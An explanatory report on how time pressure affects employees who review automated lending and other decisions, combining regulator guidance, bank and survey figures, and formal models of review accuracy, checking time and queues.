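# Time pressure on human review of automated decisions in organisations

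## Human review and the sources of time pressure

In human review of automated decisions, an employee (the reviewer) checks what software has decided, or is about to decide, about a person and can change the result. Banks use it for loan applications, insurers for claims, employers for recruitment and public bodies for benefits. A decision is automated if software makes it or in effect settles it by its recommendation.

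Speed is a large part of the appeal of automation. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists quicker decisions first among the benefits of automated decision-making (ADM), particularly for organisations with a large volume of information to analyse. The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), also attributes adoption to pressure for efficiency. Human review is then the slow step. If the number of cases grows and the number of reviewers does not, reviewers have less time for each case.

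### One loan application

Suppose someone asks a bank for an £8,000 car loan. She enters her employer, income and rent in an online form. The bank's system adds her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of who has borrowed and who has repaid.

The system then computes a score. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for US bank examiners, describes the simplest method. The lender assigns points to answers such as length of employment, time at the current address and income, and adds them up. Credit bureaus also sell scores. The best-known American one, FICO, runs from 300 to 850 in its classic version and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. The chapter's text dates from 2007, and lenders may now use machine learning to produce the score,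 but the steps around it are much the same.

A lender turns credit scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off. It lends to applicants who score at or above the cut-off and refuses the rest. Management sets the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad loans. Some lenders use a band of scores instead, and applicants inside the band get what the FDIC calls "additional judgmental review". Suppose this bank automatically approves scores of 640 or more, automatically refuses scores below 600, and sends the cases in between to a person. The applicant scores 615, so her case becomes a referral, which is a case the software passes to a person instead of deciding alone.

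What the reviewer does next varies by lender, but the American mortgage market has a written procedure. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders, runs an underwriting program that returns the result "Refer with Caution" when a loan's combined risk factors are too high. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out what the lender should do about it:

- check that the income, assets and debts in the system are accurate and complete;
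- look for information outside the submitted data that could have affected the result;
- correct the application if necessary and run it again;
- check the credit report for errors;
- find out whether extenuating circumstances lay behind any serious trouble in the borrower's past.

If the result stands, the lender may still underwrite the loan by hand where the loan type allows it. Almost every item on that list requires opening a document or contacting someone. The work matters because a wrong entry in a credit report produces a wrong score, as the FDIC points out.

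### Before the decision, on request, and afterwards

The car-loan referral is an example of prior review, in which a person checks the case before the decision takes effect. Prior review can change the most. If the reviewer finds an error, the applicant never receives the wrong refusal. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) uses the term "human involvement" for it, and puts the check before the organisation applies the decision, at a time when the reviewer can still alter it. (The text is a draft from March 2026, and in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, the regulator still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.)

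If she had scored 580, the bank would have refused her without anyone reviewing the decision. She could then ask for a person to review it. This is review on request, or "human intervention" in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It can reverse the outcome for the person who asks, but it doesn't help people who accept their refusals, and it can't undo the weeks of delay. One advantage over prior review is that the applicant can send in evidence the software never had. A run of reversals may also point to a fault in the software, which is why the ICO wants organisations to monitor the results.

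The third arrangement is to check a sample of decisions later. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to draw a random sample every month, either 10% of their loans or a statistically valid number, and to re-examine each full file. Lenders also make a second selection that targets riskier loans. They must finish selection, review and reporting within 90 days of the month the loan was funded. By then the borrower owns the house, so the check can only change how the lender handles later loans. Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide* (2023) presents the results as feedback for that purpose.

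Fannie Mae (2025) also allows lenders to check a sample of loans before funding, based on 10% of the current month's projected volume. A reviewer who finds a defect at that stage can presumably still stop the loan. But most loans go unchecked, which is why the ICO does not accept spot checks as human involvement.

### Time needed and time available

A reviewer is under time pressure when a case needs more time than the reviewer has for it. Both the time needed and the time available can change.

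The time a reviewer needs for a case depends on what they have to decide. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving may take less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In lending, comparing a payslip with a form might take a minute, while working out a self-employed applicant's income from two years of accounts might take most of an hour.

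Time per case is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of cases they must review. Ten reviewers with six productive hours each have 10 × 6 × 60 = 3,600 minutes a day. This allows 12 minutes per case with 300 referrals a day, but only 2 minutes with 1,800. Referrals can rise this much even if the number of applications stays the same. If the bank receives 6,000 applications a day, a referral band that covers 5% of them produces 300 referrals, and one that covers 30% produces 1,800. A manager who widens the band to get more human judgement, without hiring more reviewers, leaves them less time to judge each case.

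Average review times also don't show how much longer the hard files take. Suppose that 240 of the 300 referrals are routine and need 5 minutes each, and the other 60 need 40 minutes each. The total is 3,600 minutes, exactly what the team has. With 1,800 referrals in the same mix, the work would take 21,600 minutes, six times the team's capacity. If the reviewers cut the 1,440 routine cases to a minute each, they would have 6 minutes for each of the 360 hard ones instead of the 40 needed.

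### Where the pressure comes from

Some of the pressure comes from deadlines set outside the organisation. According to the ICO, a UK organisation that receives a request to review an automated decision has one month to act, with two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Customers impose deadlines too, since an applicant who hears nothing may borrow elsewhere. Even though a review takes only 12 minutes, the one-month deadline starts to matter when cases queue.

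A backlog also creates time pressure. If the same ten reviewers spend 12 minutes per case but receive 330 referrals a day instead of 300, thirty cases carry over each day. After twenty working days, 600 are waiting, which is two full days' work for the whole team. Even if nobody orders reviewers to hurry, the organisation can clear the queue only by adding hours or staff, reducing referrals, or spending less time on each case. Fannie Mae requires lenders to notify it in writing if their sample checks fall more than one 30-day cycle behind. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and advisers at public employment offices had the authority to override it. The EDPS lists excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines among the reasons the advisers could not supervise it properly, so the case cannot show how much workload contributed by itself.

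Management can also set the pace directly with a throughput target, a number of cases to finish in a given period, whether or not pay depends on it. A target applies on quiet days as well as busy ones. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *How Fintechs Facilitated Fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), a congressional staff report on US pandemic loans to small businesses, quotes emails between executives at Kabbage, an online lender. They discussed giving contract reviewers "crystal clear" expectations "in terms of output per hour". The investigators did not establish that Kabbage introduced the quota.

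Finally, reviewers may hurry because they want to be done. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked student tests. The two exercises had 41 answers each, which left about 15 seconds per answer to check them all. Most participants began by regrading everything and found that they could not finish. They then discussed better ways to choose which answers to check, such as looking at borderline fails or unusual answers. But all four groups also discussed aiming to finish fast and have fun, and participants in two groups pursued this aim by checking the easiest answers. Some described themselves as bored or tired. These were small interface design workshops with a time limit, so they show that the motive exists but not how strong it would be in an office with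 no deadline.

The way to relieve time pressure depends on its source. Extra staff will shorten a backlog, but they will not help much if management sets a target for each reviewer, and they will not make reviewing file after file less monotonous.

### Automation bias, overreliance, override and rubber-stamping

Suppose the software recommends refusing the applicant with 615 points because her credit report lists an unpaid debt of £900. But she has repaid it, and a bank statement in the file shows the payment.

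Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Here the reviewer reads the recommendation, finds the £900 debt in the credit report, takes that as confirmation and never opens the bank statement. The EDPS, drawing on a 2017 paper about aviation, notes that urgent work can make the tendency worse. People also defer to a system when the work isn't urgent, because it seems to know more than they do.

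Overreliance means following the software's recommendation when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might refuse a car loan because the software wrongly recommended refusal. Experimenters measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers follow. If the software is wrong in 50 cases and reviewers follow it in 20 of them, the rate is 40%. Calculating the rate requires cases where the right answer is known, and lenders seldom have many of these because they can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Automation bias can also be present without overreliance, because a reviewer who follows the software without opening a bank statement still makes the right decision when the software is right.

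An override is a decision that departs from the software's output. For example, a reviewer might see a payment in an applicant's statement and approve a loan that the software had rejected. If reviewers override the software in 30 of 300 cases, the override rate is 10%. Overrides can also be careless, as when a reviewer approves a weak application because the applicant was pleasant on the telephone. Bank supervisors have tended to worry about overrides. The FDIC expects lenders with a well-performing scoring system to use them with "considerable caution", and regards a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off at all.

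Rubber-stamping is approving the software's output without assessing the case, for example by clicking "confirm refusal" without opening the file. It can look like automation bias, but a reviewer who doesn't trust the software may still do it when eighty cases remain and only an hour is left. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, warned the UK regulator in comments on its draft guidance about "a human pressing a button" while the software makes the decisions that matter.

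### Why speed alone does not settle it

A reviewer can approve a case quickly and still review it properly. Suppose an application is referred because the form gives the applicant's income as £43,000 but the payslips show £34,000. The reviewer sees that the applicant has swapped two digits, corrects the entry and runs the score again. The software now recommends approval, the rest of the file is in order, and the reviewer agrees. The review might take a minute, and it resolves the only issue in the case.

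A reviewer can spend a long time on a file without assessing the decision independently. For example, a reviewer might keep a file open for fifteen minutes, copy the software's reasons into a template and confirm the refusal because the branch manager does not tolerate departures from the score. Something similar happened in Polish employment offices, where some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, according to the EDPS. More time would have helped those advisers little.

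Some fast approvals deserve suspicion. Former reviewers at Blueacorn, another company that processed pandemic loans, told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that they were supposed to spend less than 30 seconds on each application and that managers pressed them to push loans through even when they doubted the documents. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits internal documents that, according to Michigan Public (2022), encouraged staff to flag only "extremely obvious fraud". Thirty seconds might have been enough to notice a crude forgery. But even with ten minutes per application, reviewers would have missed many fake identity documents, because they had no training in spotting them and their employer did not want to hear about doubtful ones.

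The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is no better than review time as a measure of how carefully they check its recommendations. A reviewer who confirms 98% of recommendations may not be checking them, or the software may be right 98% of the time. The ICO asks organisations to record how the person took part in the decision, which gives an auditor something to examine besides review time. A very short review time can still show that a review was incomplete. A load of 1,800 referrals a day leaves 2 minutes for each, and even a conscientious reviewer who closes a file containing two years of accounts in that time has left most of it unread.

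## How fast lending and risk decisions have become: surveys and company figures

The time a reviewer has for a case depends on how many cases still reach a person and how much of each case software has already handled. Recent figures on both come mostly from lenders and surveys of financial firms. They are strong evidence that the paperwork has become faster, but much weaker evidence of how well the remaining reviewers do their work.

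### Hours saved on each file

First Internet Bank of Indiana used to spend eight to ten hours on the compliance review of an applicant for a Small Business Administration (SBA) loan, which the US government partly guarantees. It now spends less than one hour, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). The bank uses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, from a vendor called Bretton AI. A compliance review typically checks things like who owns the business and whether any owner is on a sanctions list, but not whether the business can repay. PYMNTS also reports a saving of 87%, which would leave 62 to 78 minutes, slightly more than the reported time.

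An eight-hour review can be cut to one hour with nothing lost only if at least seven of those hours went on work that the software does as well as an employee. Fetching records and copying figures between forms could account for most of that time. But if weighing the evidence used to take two hours, either the employee now does it in half the time or the software does some of it. Review times would also fall this much if reviewers had simply begun to trust the agents' findings.

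The bank estimates that the agents free 24,300 employee hours a year across four compliance workflows, the work of thirteen or fourteen people at 1,800 hours each. The chief executive, David Becker, wants the team to use the time to do twice as much business. This need not put reviewers under time pressure, because two one-hour reviews take far less time than one nine-hour review. But if some reviews turn out to need three hours, the bank will have to find time that it has already planned to spend on new loans.

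Customers Bank, in Pennsylvania, ran a pilot that closed selected commercial loans in seven days. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) gives the bank's own figure for a typical wait as 30 to 60 days. Both figures measure elapsed time, which includes periods when no one is working on the file, such as three weeks spent waiting for a borrower's tax return. A bank can therefore cut the wait sharply without changing how long anyone spends reading. The bank also selected the loans, and if it selected simple ones, the pilot overstates the gain for the rest.

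TD, a Canadian-American bank, has cut 15 hours from mortgage decisions by using an agent to gather missing documents and verify application data (Crosman, 2026, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*). ConnectOne Bank in New Jersey credits an agent from the software company nCino with a 60% cut in the time its staff spend on document-related tasks over three months (Lucy, 2026, *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*). Both banks have automated work similar to the first check on Fannie Mae's list for referred loans. Reviewers gain time for harder questions if the agents do this work accurately, but employees who no longer open payslips are unlikely to notice if an agent misreads one.

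### Loans that no employee handles

Upstart is an American company that uses AI to arrange loans for banks, credit unions and investors. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, it reported that 91% of its loans went through without a human step in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier.

The 91% covers only loans made through Upstart's marketplace. About one rate inquiry in five became a loan that quarter. The rest include inquiries from people the software turned down and people who didn't like the offer, and the 91% doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the refusals. Upstart also counts a loan as fully automated if Upstart itself required no human involvement, so an employee of a partner bank could apparently still have looked at it. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, Upstart counts only the steps up to approval, because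 some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money goes out.

Automation also varies a lot by product. In the first quarter of 2026, just over a quarter of Upstart's home loans were fully automated, and they took an average of six days from application to signing, according to the *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Upstart's overall automation rate is high because most of its loans are small and unsecured.

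The number of loans needing a person can grow even when their share stays about the same. Upstart made 372,599 loans in the second quarter of 2025 and 558,014 in the same quarter of 2026. If 8% of the first number and 9% of the second needed a person, the total needing one rose from about 30,000 to about 50,000. The 50,000 figure is somewhat too high, because the loan count includes draws on a new credit line that the automation percentage leaves out. Over the same year, Upstart's spending on verifying borrowers and servicing loans rose by 34%, more slowly than the number of loans needing a person. This is consistent with staff spending less time on each of those loans. But the spending also covers systems and the collection of payments on older loans, so it doesn't show whether staff time per loan fell.

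Upstart says it has kept fraud very low while automating more. The same filing shows that it paid $22.6 million in the quarter to buy back loans or compensate their owners, up from an immaterial amount a year earlier. Such payments can follow from identity theft, a loan that did not match its description, or a breach of lending law. A human check might have caught some of these errors, but the total covers too many kinds of problem to measure them.

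### How many firms let AI decide alone

Upstart is an unusually automated lender. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, surveyed a wider group of 196 firms and published the results on 26 October 2026. The detailed questions about AI agents were answered by 105 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of these 105 had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and carry out actions with little human involvement as they acted. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them within the next year, for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

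The survey questions were about agents, but a lender can automate decisions without one. The bank in the car-loan example does so with score cut-offs, a method that predates modern AI by decades. The survey therefore doesn't show that people still make nearly all the decisions. Its percentages are also shares of firms or systems, not of decisions, and one credit model may handle far more cases than dozens of internal writing assistants. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all those reported, and that firms rated only about 7% of systems as highly material.

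The 2% of firms in 2026 and the 2% of AI uses in the two regulators' 2024 survey measure different things, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy has stood still. DIGIT reported at the time of the 2024 survey that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. About a quarter of the uses with some automated decision-making were semi-autonomous. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* quotes the definition of a semi-autonomous system as one that makes a range of decisions but needs "human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions", which at a lender means a referral.

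Definitions matter even more in comparisons between surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. In the UK survey, 46% of firms had agents that carried out actions within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval only for certain actions. Counting those agents as autonomous would raise the UK figure far above 2%.

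*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 18% of the banks had fully working governance of their AI, and 19% monitored their models for performance drift in real time. FT Longitude, the Financial Times's research firm, produced the study with SAS and Microsoft. Both companies sell banks the kind of software the study asks about, including tools for controlling AI, so they benefit from a finding that banks want autonomous decisions and lack the controls for them.

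The commercial interest is a reason to doubt the urgency of the message more than its basic direction. The UK regulators, who have nothing to sell, found a similar gap, with 94% of firms having a general AI policy but only around half reporting ongoing monitoring. Expectations about 2031 are still a weak guide to what will happen, and bank leaders may know little about how long their staff spend on a file. In the FT Longitude survey, almost two-thirds of the leaders would accept a model with little or no explanation of its decisions if it performed better than an explainable one. This bears directly on reviewers, because a reviewer who gets a refusal without reasons has to reconstruct the case from the documents, which takes longer than checking a stated reason against them.

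### Independent evidence on speed and defaults

Research on American mortgages from 2010 to 2016 provides a check on lenders' own claims. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) used records of individual loans to compare lenders that took the whole application online with other lenders, adjusting for differences between the borrowers and the loans. The online lenders processed applications about 20% faster, and their borrowers did not default more often. The online lenders also coped better when applications surged, which is when reviewers elsewhere run short of time.

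A gain of 20% is small compared with those claimed in 2026, such as a 77% cut from 30 days to seven. The older result doesn't refute the new figures, because software has improved greatly since 2016. But it compared many lenders over several years, while Customers Bank compared selected loans in a pilot with its own typical wait.

The finding on defaults is the best available evidence that lenders can decide faster without being careless. However, default rates cover only people who received a loan. If a lender speeds up by wrongly refusing self-employed applicants whose accounts take an hour to read, its default rate may even fall. The study also compared different lenders, each with its own staff, systems and customers, so it can't show what happens when one lender gives the same reviewers half the time.

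### From reading files to checking exceptions and memos

When software settles the easy cases, those left for reviewers take longer on average. In the earlier example, reviewers received 300 referrals a day, 240 of them routine and 60 hard. If new software settled all the routine ones, it would remove 80% of the cases but only a third of the work, because the hard ones would still need 2,400 of the original 3,600 minutes. The average case would then need 40 minutes instead of 12. If a manager cut the team by four-fifths to match the shorter queue, the two remaining reviewers would have only 12 minutes for each hard case. A quota set when most cases were easy would have the same effect.

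Customers' expectations change too. Once most applicants get an answer in minutes, a two-day referral looks like a fault in the service, even if that was quick a few years ago. Upstart describes its long-term aim as approving borrowers "instantly and effortlessly".

In business lending, staff traditionally write a credit memo that describes the company, analyses its accounts and recommends whether to lend. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score borrowers and draft these memos, often without updating their own rules. Staff have to go through the accounts to write a memo, but they can read a finished one in ten minutes and sign it if the figures add up and the argument makes sense.

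This kind of check usually catches contradictions but often misses omissions. Suppose a manufacturer earns 60% of its revenue from one customer, whose contract ends in March. The contract is in the file, but the AI's memo doesn't mention it. Nothing in the memo looks wrong, so the reviewer can discover the problem only by opening the contract, which the memo was supposed to make unnecessary. How much time the memo saves therefore depends on how many of the underlying documents the bank still expects someone to read.

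*The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in February 2026 people in the industry told the Bank of England that the "human-in-the-loop" model, in which a person approves or can stop what the software does, was breaking down as firms used more AI. In *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon summarises an international survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in similar terms, saying that traditional manual oversight does not suit the technology and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Firms that want to automate further have a reason to describe human review as outdated, so the industry's view deserves somewhat less weight.

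Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are also starting to fear "automation complacency", in which staff stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. This could happen even when reviewers have enough time. If one AI-written memo in fifty contains a serious error, a reviewer who reads ten a day will meet about one a week, and will lose nothing by skimming the other forty-nine. Bankers' fears don't show how often reviewers miss the error, and a bank can't work that out from the hours it saved or the share of loans it automated.

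## What formal models predict when review time is short

Under certain assumptions, a formal model can show how reviewers' error rate should change with the time they have per case. Most of the models below treat the reviewer as rational, so careless approval in them results from the time limit, the queue or the pay rather than from laziness.

### What a reviewer can learn in a fixed time

Signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, provides a simple model of a reviewer who has t seconds to confirm or override the software's recommendation.

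In the model, each second of reading gives the reviewer one piece of evidence, represented by a number. A positive number is evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and a negative number that it is right. The numbers average +k if the recommendation is wrong and −k if it is right, where the constant k is the signal strength. In both cases they have a standard deviation of 1, so any single number can have the wrong sign.

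After t seconds, the numbers add up to +kt or −kt on average, and their sum has a standard deviation of √t because independent fluctuations partly cancel. Dividing the sum by √t gives a score x with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +q or −q, where q = k√t. Reading four times as long therefore only doubles q.

The reviewer also knows something before opening the file. If the software is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 that this recommendation is right. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the score on those odds. The bell curves for x, centred on +q and −q, have heights in the ratio e^(2qx), so the odds that the recommendation is wrong become e^(2qx)/19. A reviewer who regards a missed error and a mistaken override as equally bad will override when these odds exceed 1, which requires

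x > ln(19)/(2q) = 1.472/q.

When the recommendation is wrong, x varies around +q, and the chance that it clears this bar is

Φ(q − 1.472/q).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. When the recommendation is right, the chance of a mistaken override is Φ(−q − 1.472/q). With a signal strength of 0.2 per root-second, the results are:

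| Seconds per case | q | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 1.4 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.05% | 0.002% |

The software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer with 100 seconds per case catches 45 of these errors but overturns 3 correct recommendations, which leaves 8 wrong decisions. With 25 seconds per case, 40 wrong decisions remain, and with 4 seconds, almost all 50 remain.

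The four-second reviewer does best by confirming every recommendation. Overriding whenever the evidence leans towards an error would catch 33 of the 50 wrong recommendations but overturn 327 of the 950 right ones. A reviewer who knows this may as well not open the file, so rubber-stamping can be a rational response to a short limit. The same person might catch nine errors in ten if given 100 seconds.

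These figures depend on how the reviewer weighs the two mistakes. If a missed error is five times as bad as a mistaken override, the threshold falls from 1.472/q to 0.668/q. The reviewer then catches 63% rather than 32% of wrong recommendations in 25 seconds, but also overturns nearly 5% of the right ones.

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on how reliable the software is on the cases that reach a person. A bank refers doubtful cases, so the software might be right on only 70% of them, and a 25-second review would then catch 72% of its errors. If the software were right on 99% of them, the same review would catch only 10%. After a software upgrade, an equally careful reviewer can therefore catch a smaller share of errors, although fewer wrong decisions will get through in total.

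The least realistic assumption is that evidence arrives steadily. In the earlier example of the £900 debt, the credit report supports the refusal and one bank statement refutes it. If finding and reading that statement takes a minute, a reviewer with 25 seconds catches no errors and a reviewer with 90 seconds catches almost all of them. Extra time is useless if the reviewer spends it rereading the credit report that misled the software. A better-arranged file can greatly reduce the time a reviewer needs. Doubling the signal strength to 0.4 raises the catch rate at 25 seconds to 90%, as much as quadrupling the time would.

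### When another minute is worth spending

Reviewers often have some control over how long a review takes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a minute of a reviewer's time costs a bank 50p. If the next minute has a 1% chance of finding an error that would cost £200, it prevents an expected loss of £2 and is worth spending. After the obvious checks, the chance may fall to 0.2%. Another minute would then prevent an expected loss of only 40p, so the reviewer should stop.

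Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives this rule a precise form, with every cost measured in minutes. Let p be the probability that the output contains an error, m the average time needed to find an error that is there, and c the time saved later by finding it now, after subtracting the time to repair it. Lijo assumes that the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially, so after v minutes of checking the probability that an unfound error remains is p·e^(−v/m). The next minute finds roughly a fraction 1/m of what remains. Checking stops paying when p·e^(−v/m)·c/m falls to 1, which gives a best checking time of

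v = m·ln(pc/m).

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find (m) and 10 to repair, but loses 600 minutes if missed. Catching it therefore saves 590 minutes (c), before counting the time spent finding it. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 9 minutes. If 1% are wrong, 50 seconds is enough. Below an error rate of 0.85% (m/c), checking takes more time than it saves.

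A brief review is therefore right if errors are rare, do little harm, or are easy to find. Suppose the only likely error is a mistyped income that a glance at the payslip would reveal, so that m is half a minute instead of 5 minutes. Even with 5% of outputs wrong, the best checking time falls to 2 minutes, and the reviewer misses only about one error in 60.

The model also predicts that, as long as the software's error rate stays above m/c, better software speeds up a reviewer who follows the rule but doesn't make the decisions more accurate. The reviewer still lets errors through in the same share of cases, which is 0.85% in the example.

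The rule gives a different answer if the reviewer doesn't bear the loss. Suppose the bank and the applicant lose a combined 600 minutes to a missed error, but the reviewer expects only 60 minutes of trouble from it. Then c is 50, and the reviewer has no reason to check anything until the error rate passes 10%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same argument about programmers who skim AI-written code. It also describes research in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

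A wrong belief about the software's error rate has a similar effect. If the true rate is 10% and the reviewer thinks it is 1%, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes of work per case, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per case. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested several of the assumptions. The logarithmic formula fails with other detection curves, but trusting the software too much still never makes a reviewer slower or more accurate. In an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, telling it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value made it check seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. But its checking was all-or-nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change, and the result is weak evidence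 about human reviewers.

Lijo's model and the signal detection model make different predictions about very short reviews. In Lijo's model, if errors take an average of 5 minutes to find, a one-minute check catches 18% of them, and the first minute catches more than any later minute. In the signal detection model, the first few seconds are almost worthless. The predictions differ because Lijo's reviewer finds proof, such as a payslip that contradicts the form, while the other reviewer gathers hints that have to outweigh a strong presumption in the software's favour. A short time limit should therefore do more damage to judgements, such as whether a self-employed applicant's income will last, than to comparisons of one figure with another.

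### Advice from software to a reviewer with little attention

Neither model explains how the software's help changes what the reviewer chooses to read. *Human and Machine*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, studies this using rational inattention, a theory in which people can learn whatever they like but learning takes mental effort. The parameter λ represents how much effort attention takes, measured against the value of one correct decision. Time pressure and multitasking raise λ.

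In one model, the software assesses part of the case perfectly and without any effort from the reviewer. If that part is bad, the application should be refused. If it is good, the applicant is more likely to qualify, and the reviewer has to judge the rest. Without the software, a reviewer refuses an application unread if the applicant's chance of qualifying is below 1/(e^(1/λ) + 1), and approves it unread if the chance is above 1 minus that value.

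When λ = 1, the two limits are 27% and 73%. If one applicant in five qualifies, the unaided reviewer refuses everyone without reading the files and is wrong in 20% of cases. If software first rules out 60% of applicants, all of them unqualified, half of the remaining 40% qualify. Because 50% lies between the two limits, the reviewer starts to study these files. Errors fall to about 11% of all cases, but half of them are wrongful approvals, which the unaided reviewer never made.

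This example illustrates the main finding of *Human and Machine*, that the software always improves overall accuracy but can make one type of error more common. It can also make the reviewer work harder when they are most short of attention. If λ were 0.5 in the example, the reviewer would read files even without the software, and its help would slightly reduce the total effort.

A bank that expects the software to relieve its busiest reviewers could therefore be disappointed. But the model treats time pressure as a penalty for taking longer, not as a fixed deadline. A reviewer who has to close each file in 30 seconds can't put in the extra effort the model predicts, however worthwhile it has become.

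The guarantee that advice always helps also depends on reviewers knowing how reliable the advice is. Boyacı and colleagues extend the model to software that makes mistakes and to reviewers who distrust it. Accuracy still doesn't fall, though distrust can increase wrongful refusals among applicants the reviewer was inclined to approve. The guarantee doesn't cover Lijo's reviewer, who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10%.

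### Why queues shorten reviews

Suppose a reviewer takes 6 minutes per case on average, so can finish 10 an hour, and receives 8 an hour. The reviewer is free a fifth of the time, but cases still wait because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer than 6 minutes. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1/(s − a) hours, where s is the number of cases the reviewer can finish in an hour and a is the number that arrive. Here it is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes.

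If arrivals rise to 9.5 an hour, the average becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or 2 hours. A 19% increase in workload has made applicants wait four times as long, although the reviewer still has some free time. To restore the 30-minute average without hiring anyone, the reviewer has to finish 11.5 cases an hour, cutting the time per case from 6 minutes to about 5.2.

That cut in review time does little harm by itself. Suppose a six-minute review catches 90% of wrong recommendations, so that q is 2. The signal detection model then predicts that the shorter review catches 86%. But if arrivals double to 16 an hour, keeping the 30-minute average requires reviews of 3 minutes 20 seconds, which catch 69%.

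The simple formula assumes that cases arrive independently at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow a particular spread, the exponential distribution. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that works for any spread of review times. The average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + C²)/2 × average review time,

where ρ is the share of the time the reviewer is busy and C is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average.

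This matters for the mix of files in the first example, where four in five are routine and take 5 minutes each, and the rest are hard and take 40. If a single reviewer receives four such files an hour, the average wait is 57 minutes. Approving every routine file unread would cut the average review from 12 minutes to 8 and the average wait to 23 minutes. Halving the time spent on each hard file would also cut the average review to 8 minutes, but it would cut the average wait to 7 minutes. A manager who considers only the queue therefore has more reason to rush the hard files, which most need the time, than to skip the routine ones.

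A careful organisation would also want its reviewers to take some account of the queue. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, model a diagnostician who must decide after each test whether to run another. Another test makes the diagnosis more accurate but delays everyone waiting. When to stop therefore depends on both the results so far and the length of the queue, and when the queue is long, the best decision may rest on very little evidence.

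Bartolucci and Vivo apply the same idea to the review of AI output. In their model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of the reviewer's time, including the effect of delaying other cases, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss if an error is missed. A busier queue raises θ, so the reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In their worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error would be checked before the shift but not after it, even though errors have become more common.

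People don't follow these rules exactly. The laboratory study *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* found that participants adjusted too little to the length of the queue, so they stopped gathering information too soon when it was short and too late when it was long. If office reviewers are similar, they will read more during busy periods than they should according to the theory, unless a manager hurries them or they have a target to meet. They may also leave some of their time unused on quiet days, so spare capacity alone won't guarantee thorough reviews.

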